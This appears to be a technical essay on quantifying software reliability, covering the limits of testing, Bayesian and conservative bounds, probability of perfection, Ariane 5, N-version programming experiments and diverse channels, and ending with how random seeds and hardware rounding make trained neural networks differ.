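Experts who widen their estimates to be safe generally make the long-run forecast more optimistic if the average stays the same. This assumes that the first failure ends the system's service, as it might for a rocket. An operator who can tolerate failures and carry on would care about the total number of failures, which depends only on the average.

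### The limits argued in 1993

A run of 1,000 tests could not come close to supporting the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did not think the target excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They asked whether anyone could know that a program had met the target.

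They considered a program that runs continuously and a tester who begins with no useful knowledge of its failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀+t), so the program has an even chance of running as long again as it already has. This is the 1,000-demand result in continuous time. To conclude that the program has an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the tester would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

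Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. A program that just meets it has a mean time between failures of ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1,141,550 years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

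Testers usually repair faults as they find them, and engineers use models to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these models to data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six faults had cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to about 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs. Testing ten inputs a second, it would take about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults.

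Progress in testing slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running.

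A tester with good reasons to trust a program before testing it can justify a strong reliability claim with less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini considered a tester who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their solutions, the tester must believe before testing that the chance is 46%, and 1,000 hours of testing without a failure then raise it to 50%.

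Such a belief could come from confidence in the way a company develops software. But suppose that a method has produced ten programs, all of which met an extreme target, and that nobody had any prior view of the method's success rate. Under a uniform prior, the next program has an 11/12 chance of meeting the target, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing it. In practice, engineers seldom know for certain that even the first ten programs met the target.

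Testing time depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing could demonstrate the required reliability in 1.32 years for a program that receives one input a day and needs a tenth of a second to test each one. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so its testing can't be shortened this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that people often credit them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which they never proposed. They accept that cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. As the tests grow, however, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is realistic and whether the checking software detects every wrong answer.

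### Conservative Bayesian inference

The uniform prior is convenient but strange, since it gives an untested program an expected failure probability of one half. An expert could usually do better, though few could justify a complete distribution for p. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only a few beliefs, and the analyst searches for the prior that fits them and gives the most pessimistic forecast.

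Bishop and colleagues begin with an expert who holds a single belief, that p is below some value y with confidence 1−x. In the worst case consistent with this, p equals y if the expert is right and equals 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance that the next demand fails is then

x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000 can therefore claim a failure probability no better than about 1 in 100. The 1% of doubt accounts for nearly all of that figure.

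Engineers sometimes allow for their doubt by claiming less than they believe. At Sizewell B, the target changed from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 because experts could not agree that the evidence supported the stricter figure. The regulators accepted the change partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler back-up system. Bishop and colleagues recall an argument at the time that anyone reasonably confident in 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. By their formula, that step requires about 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure, much more than "reasonably confident" usually means.

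Safe operation can quickly reduce the effect of doubt about a safety case. Strigini (2025) uses the example of a safety case that gives a mishap probability of 1 in 10 million per mission and has a 90% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the probability is 1 in 100, so the overall probability is about 1 in 1,000. If those were the only two possibilities, 1,000 missions without a mishap would practically rule out the higher probability and lower the overall probability to about 1 in 7 million.

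A conservative analyst would allow the 10% of doubt to fall on any value of p, because the bad possibility may not be so easy to detect. Before the first mission, the worst case is a system that always fails, and the combined figure is 1 in 10. After 1,000 safe missions, that case is no longer possible. The worst case is then a p of about 1 in 1,000, which is low enough to have escaped notice but still high enough to be dangerous, and the combined figure is about 1 in 25,000. This is still much higher than 1 in 7 million, and the difference comes entirely from what the analyst assumes about the 10%.

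Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, support such doubt with the examples of the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong. One practical response is to begin with limited use. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) develops the mathematics for doing this with self-driving cars, starting with a modest claim about the risk in that early period and letting safe operation support a larger claim later. The method depends on people accepting the early risk, since the cars gather the evidence on public roads.

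### The probability of perfection

Under a uniform prior, the predicted chance that a program will keep working falls toward zero as the number of future demands grows. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of passing the next million demands is only 0.1%. The uniform prior spreads belief over a continuous range, so it gives no probability to the failure probability p being exactly zero. But a short, simple program may contain no faults, in which case it would pass all million demands.

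The probability of perfection is the probability that a program will never fail in a given use. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase: the fraction of perfect programs among all those a development process could produce, and an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. The second meaning is the relevant one for a finished program.

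Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how the possibility that software has no faults changes a long-run forecast. If the probability that a system is fault-free is P, its chance of surviving any number of demands is at least P. A system with a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per demand has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 demands. A 90% probability of being fault-free would give at least that chance over 10,000 demands or 10 billion.

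They combine this belief with clean tests and take the worst case for the programs that do have faults. In that case, p is 0 with probability P and some value q otherwise. After n clean tests, the chance of surviving m more demands is

[P + (1−P)(1−q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1−P)(1−q)^n]

The analyst picks the q that minimizes this. A q near 1 would have caused a failure during the tests, and a q near 0 would rarely cause one, so the worst value lies in between. For 1,000 tests, another 1,000 demands and P = 50%, the worst q is about 1 in 1,100.

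The table compares three forecasts after 1,000 clean tests. For the last column, P was 50% before the tests, and each row uses the worst q for that number of demands.

| Further demands | p known to be 1/1,002 | Uniform prior | 50% belief in perfection, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 60% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 1% | 52% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.1% | 50% |

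The last column depends heavily on the 50%, which did not come from the tests. One argument for using it is that careful development aims to remove all faults. Inspections and proofs can also find faults that would rarely cause a failure, so if they support any claim, it is that the program may have no faults. They give little reason to pick a particular failure rate such as 1 in 100,000. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* derives a probability of perfection from other evidence, the failure-free records of earlier, similar systems produced by the same process.

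Nobody can directly check an estimated probability that a program has no faults, which is the main weakness of this approach. A long record without failures fits a fault-free program, but it also fits one with a fault that very rarely causes a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well when they get prompt feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but few software experts get any. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether confidence in the absence of faults leads to sound predictions, which implies that the approach still lacked such experimental support.

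A high probability of perfection is not enough to protect passengers on the first flights. Strigini and Povyakalo consider aircraft software with a 90% chance of having no dangerous fault. If a dangerous fault could cause a failure on 1 flight in 100, the risk on the first flight would be 1 in 1,000. Testing is good at ruling out faults that cause failures as often as 1 flight in 100. Confidence in perfection and a moderate number of tests therefore cover different parts of the risk, and together they are more convincing than either alone.

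A single genuine failure proves that the software is not perfect. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), one failure can also, under some conservative priors, make it impossible to demonstrate the required confidence in certain reliability targets, however long the software then runs without failing.

### Testing and proof

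The shop's delivery program fails on orders of exactly £50, which make up 1 order in 200. A test of 100 random orders would miss the fault 61% of the time, and a test of 1,000 would miss it 0.7% of the time. An attempted proof compares the program's rule, "more than 50", with the written requirement, "50 or more", for every possible order, so it fails at 50 regardless of which orders happen to come up in testing.

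If the written requirement had also said "more than 50", the proof would have succeeded and customers would still have paid too much. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality. People and proof-checking software also make mistakes. An engineer who finds an error in a proof doesn't learn how often the program fails, which might be very rarely or all the time.

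*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) uses the probability of perfection to connect evidence from proofs with evidence from tests. An assessor lists the ways a proof could mislead, weighs each one, and estimates the probability that the program is perfect. The assessor can then combine that probability with test results to make a forecast. The probability would be easier to assign if engineers recorded how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting such figures.

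Some methods of analysis can measure a failure rate as well as find a fault. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that finding a failing input shows only that failure is possible, and that not finding one does not establish a rate either. When a program is simple enough, an analyst can work out exactly which inputs lead to a faulty path and add up their probabilities, as with the shop's orders. For parts of a program that are too complicated for this, the analyst has to go back to random samples and accept some statistical uncertainty.

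### When test results stop applying

The calculations above all assume that the tests resemble real use. If the same shop tested only round-number baskets, or only orders under £40, its thousand successes would support a claim about only those orders. Tests that concentrate on difficult inputs are often better at finding faults, but an engineer cannot treat their results as random draws from the profile.

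A language model's accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of tasks it is given. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine easier questions for every harder one would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the reverse mix about 59%. These mixes are only illustrations, because measuring a real one would require recording the languages, subjects and skills of actual users.

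The tests must also be independent, or the tester must allow for the dependence. Running the payroll program 1,000 times on the same salaries amounts to one test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative approach to dependent tests. An assessor states how confident they are that successive results are independent or correlated, and the method finds the worst case consistent with that confidence.

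Changing a program weakens the evidence from earlier tests, even if the change is an improvement. Suppose a developer adds a small feature after 1,000 clean tests, and the tester thinks there is a 5% chance that it introduced a fault. If the tester knows nothing about how often that fault would cause failures and uses a uniform prior for its failure probability, the program's expected failure probability rises from 0.1% to about 2.6%. A hundred clean tests of the new version would remove nearly all of this increase, because under a uniform prior most possible faults cause frequent failures. Those tests would provide little evidence of whether the change introduced a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 demands.

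Repairs carry the same risk. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount, and that some large systems reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good. How much the program's earlier record still counts depends on how sure the engineer is that the change did not affect the rest of the program. Keeping the changed part separate from the rest makes that easier to judge.

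A change of use can invalidate an estimated failure rate without invalidating a claim of perfection. The shop that sells mostly £25 vouchers, where half the orders come to £50, could not rely on a hundred successful orders from the first shop, because its own first order might well fail. If the program had contained no fault for any order, it would have worked in both shops. Strigini and Povyakalo conclude that a probability of perfection can still apply when a program moves to a new user, provided the range of possible inputs and the correct responses stay the same.

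## Why copies and independent versions fail together

When testing cannot show that one system is reliable enough, engineers often install a second as a backup. Suppose a pump fails on 1 demand in 1,000 because its parts wear out. If a second such pump fails independently of the first, both fail on only 1 demand in a million. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes the large gains from duplicated hardware to this independence of physical wear.

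Now suppose that neither pump ever wears out, but both run the same control program, which has a fault that affects 1 demand in 1,000. The two copies receive the same readings and fail on the same demands, so the pair still fails on 1 demand in 1,000, as would a set of ten.

### The loss of Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software.

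During the flight, the software tried to convert a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the format can hold. The unit detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle.

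The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster. The calculation that failed was meant to align the unit before launch and was not useful in flight. On the earlier rockets it kept running for a short time after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature.

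The developers had found seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small enough. They also wanted to limit the computer's workload. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked the variables against it.

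Shutting down a unit is a reasonable response to a random hardware fault, since the other unit is probably healthy. The Board traced the decision to respond this way to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. On this flight, the response shut down both units, although they were in working order.

Before the launch, the uncertainty about this failure was epistemic. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The engineers who simulated the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. Without a correction, a second rocket on the same trajectory would have lost both units again.

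### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One remedy is N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from the same requirements without consulting each other. The system runs the versions in parallel and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

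Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. A version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each version got a different set of tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

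The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

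Programmers living on opposite sides of the country still wrote programs that failed together. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, but would have done so only about twice if their failures had been independent.

Some of the shared failures came from an incomplete understanding of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. However, versions that contained the same mistake did not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions, but this mistake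 made more than one version fail on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson offered several possible explanations for the shared failures. Parts of the problem may be harder than others, or compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They doubted that ambiguous requirements were the cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version programming does not work.

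Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment as a small class project with casual methods and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions of a flight-control program, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one pair of identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were of good quality. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA tests may have been harder. They also pointed out that the flight-control study did not test for independence. It counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. The study's 64-page specification also dictated many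 of the algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ. A later NASA experiment with 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

The reply is convincing about the statistics. Better methods might well have left fewer faults, but the critics had no data showing that the remaining ones would cause independent failures. However, the programs were only a few hundred lines long and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so there is no reason to expect the same tenfold excess of shared failures in other software.

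Voting improved reliability. The average failure rate was about 0.004% for groups of three versions, roughly 17 times lower than for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 600 times lower.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Forty-eight of their programs passed the acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for groups of three, a smaller proportional gain than in 1986. Any group with two faultless versions wins every vote, which makes it less impressive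 that about two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the requirements.

An engineer cannot use these averages to determine how often two particular programs will fail together. Measuring this would require testing the pair for as long as one would test a single program with the same reliability target. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

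### Why difficult inputs cause shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the versions that programmers might write for a given set of requirements. Let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x, so that θ is high for difficult inputs and low for easy ones. Two programmers who work separately are like two independent draws from this population. On a particular input x, both of their versions fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, the chance that both fail is

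E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the probability that one randomly chosen version fails, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability E[θ]². The true probability is E[θ]² plus the variance of θ, which is never negative, so it is at least as high. The two are equal only if practically every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that half of all versions fail on each difficult input, and that no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.5% of 0.5% of inputs, or 0.0025%. But they both fail on a quarter of the difficult inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times the independent estimate. If one version has failed, the input must be difficult, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

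The mathematics is the same as for the coin with a 40% or 60% chance of heads. Eckhardt and Lee use an equivalent pair of coins and calculate a 26% chance of two tails, compared with 25% for independent tosses. When a coin is drawn once from a bag, uncertainty about its bias is epistemic, and repeated tosses would reveal the bias. Two versions of a program share an input instead, and a new input arrives each time, so someone who knew θ for every input would still have to allow for shared failures.

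The table shows four populations of versions. In each, a single version fails on 0.5% of inputs on average.

| Population | Both of two versions fail | At least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of versions fail on any given input | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| 10% of versions fail on 5% of inputs | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 50% of versions fail on 1% of inputs | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| All versions fail on 0.5% of inputs | 0.5% | 0.5% |

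Failures are independent only in the first row. In the third row, a majority vote among three versions is no more reliable than a single version, because on a difficult input the majority is just as likely to be wrong. In the last row, separately written versions are no better than copies.

If 60% of versions failed on the difficult inputs, a majority vote among three versions would fail on about 65% of them, and votes among larger groups would fail more often. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting cannot increase the average failure probability if no input causes more than half of the versions to fail.

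They also considered a milder case, in which a single version fails on 1 input in 5,000 and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. A group of five then fails about 100 times less often than one version, but would fail more than 100,000 times less often if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. They made up these figures for illustration, since nobody had measured θ for real software.

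The argument assumes only that systems are chosen at random from a population, so it also applies to neural networks trained from different seeds. Its result is an average over all possible pairs. A particular pair may fail together less often than that, or never if the two versions' faults affect different inputs.

Engineers can try to make such pairs more likely by giving the two teams different methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989. If the methods have difficulty functions θA and θB, the chance that both versions fail is

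E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It could be negative if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, and the pair would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, know of no way to claim a negative covariance with high confidence for a particular system.

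### A backup that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to avoid estimating this covariance if one of the two systems is very simple. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems, or channels, can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code. The secondary is much simpler and does not depend on software, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

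Let a be the probability that the complicated channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let b be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The first step of the analysis deals with aleatory uncertainty and takes both numbers as known. It shows that

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ a × b

The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system then fails exactly when A fails and B is imperfect. These two events are independent once their probabilities, a and b, are known. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail, but whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect,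 the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby can call b aleatory because they picture channel B as a random draw from all the programs that its development process could have produced, even though the finished channel either has a fault or does not.

B stays the same from one demand to the next, so the assessor should not treat the 1 in 100,000 risk of failure as independent on each demand. Doing so would give a 9.5% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands. The true chance is at most 1%, because there is a 99% chance that B is perfect, in which case the system will never fail.

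The second step deals with epistemic uncertainty, since an assessor does not really know a or b. The bound becomes the expected value of their product,

E[ab] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

and the assessor's beliefs about the two channels may well be correlated. For example, if A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well.

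Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, a is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1%. If they did not, a is 1 in 100 and b is 50%. Multiplying the averages of a and b gives about 1 in 16,000. The correct average of the product is about 1 in 2,000, nearly eight times higher, because the high values of a and b occur together.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that only a cause common to both channels should make an assessor's beliefs about a and b depend on each other. It might be a shared sensor or a mistake in the safety requirements. They suggest giving all such causes one probability, C, and assuming that the system always fails if any of them is present. The bound is then approximately

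C + E[a] × E[b]

They propose 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which is also a limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. If E[a] is 1 in 10,000 and E[b] is 1 in 100, their product is 1 in a million, and adding C gives a total of 11 in a million. Making B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would lower that total by only 9%, so with channels this good, checking what they have in common is more useful than improving either one.

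The Ariane 5 inquiry found that the software's specification did not include the rocket's trajectory. A separate team might have written different software for the standby unit, but its specification would have had the same omission, so the team could have made the same assumption about horizontal velocity.

### Allowing for any correlation

An assessor has to judge the value of C and may find that judgement hard to defend. Littlewood and Povyakalo derive bounds that do not require C. The assessor gives an opinion on each channel separately, and the bounds hold however strongly the two opinions are correlated.

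In the simplest case, the assessor believes that a is below some value y, with probability s of being wrong, and that b is below z, with probability t of being wrong. If s is the smaller doubt, the average failure probability of the system is at most

yz(1−t) + y(t−s) + s

In the worst case, the claim about A is wrong only when the claim about B is also wrong. With probability 1−t both claims are right, and the system fails with probability at most yz. With probability t−s only the claim about B is wrong, and B may be no help, so the system fails with probability at most y. With probability s both claims are wrong, and the system may fail on every demand.

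An assessor who is 95% confident that a is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that b is below 1 in 100, therefore cannot claim a failure probability lower than about 5%. Nearly all of that 5% comes from the assessor's doubt, as it does with a single program.

The bound improves greatly if the assessor can rule out the most extreme possibilities. Suppose the same assessor is certain that a is no more than 1 in 1,000 and b no more than 1 in 10. If both claims are wrong, the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Multiplying this rate by the 5% doubt adds at most 5 in a million to the average, and the other terms add very little. The assessor must have good reason for this certainty, because the whole improvement depends on it.

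Another bound uses the mean and standard deviation of the assessor's beliefs about each channel:

E[ab] ≤ (mean of a + standard deviation of a) × (mean of b + standard deviation of b)

Some safety assessors already multiply deliberately pessimistic figures for the two channels, hoping to compensate for a correlation they cannot measure. According to this formula, adding one standard deviation to each mean is always enough. If neither standard deviation is more than four times its mean, the resulting bound is at most 25 times the product of the means.

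For the assessor with a 10% doubt about the requirements, the formula gives about 1 in 1,200, which is safely above the correct figure of 1 in 2,000. But the standard deviations come from the assessor's beliefs. An assessor who never considered that the developers might have misunderstood the requirements would have no standard deviation to add, and would arrive at 1 in a million, which is 500 times too low.

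## How random initialisation and data order produce different networks

To sample another version from Eckhardt and Lee's population of programs, someone has to hire another team. Sampling another neural network is much easier, because an engineer can repeat the same training procedure on the same data hundreds of times and compare the results.

### The training algorithm

The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent, and the error that it reduces is called the loss. The steps are:

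1. Draw a starting value for every weight from a probability distribution.
2. Shuffle the training examples and divide them into small batches.
3. Run the network on one batch and compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly.
4. Move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining batch. This completes one pass through the data, called an epoch. Then shuffle again and start the next epoch.
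6. Stop after a planned number of epochs, or when results on a separate set of examples no longer improve.

The update in step 4 is

w_new = w − η × (1/b) × sum of ∇ℓᵢ(w) over the b examples in the batch

Here w is the list of all the weights, ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, ∇ℓᵢ(w) is its gradient, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The 50,000 training images make about 98 batches of 512, so training took about 49,000 updates.

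A network's starting weights have to differ from one another because units that start identical stay identical. Each unit combines its inputs into one number. If two units in the same layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same number for every example, so they have the same effect on the loss and the same gradient, and each update changes them equally. A layer of 1,000 such units can do no more than a single unit, however long training lasts. Shuffling the data does not separate them, since every unit receives every example.

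Random starting weights let units in the same layer learn different features. A common choice, He initialisation, draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. With 512 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0625. This scale keeps activations from growing or shrinking towards zero as they pass through many layers.

Shuffling matters because each batch stands in for the whole dataset. If a file listed all the aeroplanes first, the early updates would push the network towards answering "aeroplane" for everything. The gradient from a random batch matches the gradient for the whole dataset on average, though any particular batch will be somewhat off. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), passing through reshuffled data often reduces the loss faster than drawing examples at random with repeats.

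Shuffling the training examples can also change the result, because the result depends on their order. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which is also its output, and a loss of ½(w−y)² for a target y. The gradient is w−y. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses two examples, whose targets are 1 and 3. In that order, w moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. In the reverse order, it moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25.

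The starting weights and data order do not have to change from one run to the next. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a network whose starting weights come from fixed mathematical functions and whose batches follow a fixed schedule. Repeated training runs produced the same weights, down to the last bit.

### Where the seed enters

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) lists the starting weights, the shuffle before each epoch, and dropout among the choices that the random seed controls. Dropout sets some units' outputs to zero at random during training so that the network fits the training data less closely. Training for image classifiers often adds random cropping and flipping of the pictures, known as data augmentation. Procedural uncertainty is the variation in the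 trained network that comes from such choices when the data is held fixed.

A developer can use one seed for all these choices or a separate seed for each, so "three seeds" can mean different things in different papers. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controlled both initialisation and data order in some experiments but only initialisation in others, where the order was fixed to make the data load faster. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), according to its appendix, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs in each comparison used the same batches in the same order.

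### Rounding on parallel hardware

When Raste and colleagues trained a model 50 times on CPUs with every seed fixed, the results were identical. Large networks are usually trained on GPUs, where fixing the seeds may not be enough to make the results identical.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in whatever order they become ready, which can vary from run to run.

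Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one nondeterministic operation. No seed controls this variation, so a developer can only switch it off, which made the software Summers and Dinneen tested about 15% slower.

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained an image classifier 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The same-seed runs had 74% of the different-seed runs' standard deviation in accuracy and 87% of their standard deviation in loss. They concluded that hardware was a bigger source of variation than initialisation and data order. Their experiment does not support that, because they never varied initialisation or data order with the hardware noise switched off. Initialisation or data order alone might also have produced 74% or more of the standard deviation in accuracy.

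### Why small differences grow

Rounding would hardly matter if training always led to the same weights, as it nearly does for the simplest networks, which have no hidden layer between input and output. Their loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest value. When Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight in such a network by the smallest possible amount, the weights stayed close to their original path throughout training and no test prediction changed.

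With even one hidden layer, the loss can have many separate minima. A simplified example is a loss with a single weight, (w²−1)², which is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves a weight near 0 about 40% further from 0. If one run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001, then after 25 updates the first is within 0.1% of 1 and the second is within 0.1% of −1. The two runs reach different weights that fit equally well, although they started only 0.002 apart.

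A real network has a huge number of minima, partly because its units are interchangeable. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their weights, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million such arrangements. Two networks can therefore have very different weights and behave identically, so the distance between their weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave.

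Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to small changes. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, and changed the copy slightly. Then they trained both on the same batches, with all other random choices fixed, and measured the loss along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier, and the networks have settled in different valleys. In the one-weight example, the halfway point is w = 0, where the loss is 1.

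Changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different valleys early in training, but not later. Networks were more stable if they were wider or shallower, or if their learning rate rose more gradually at the start, but none of these measures removed the instability near initialisation. Networks pre-trained on another task were far more stable, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

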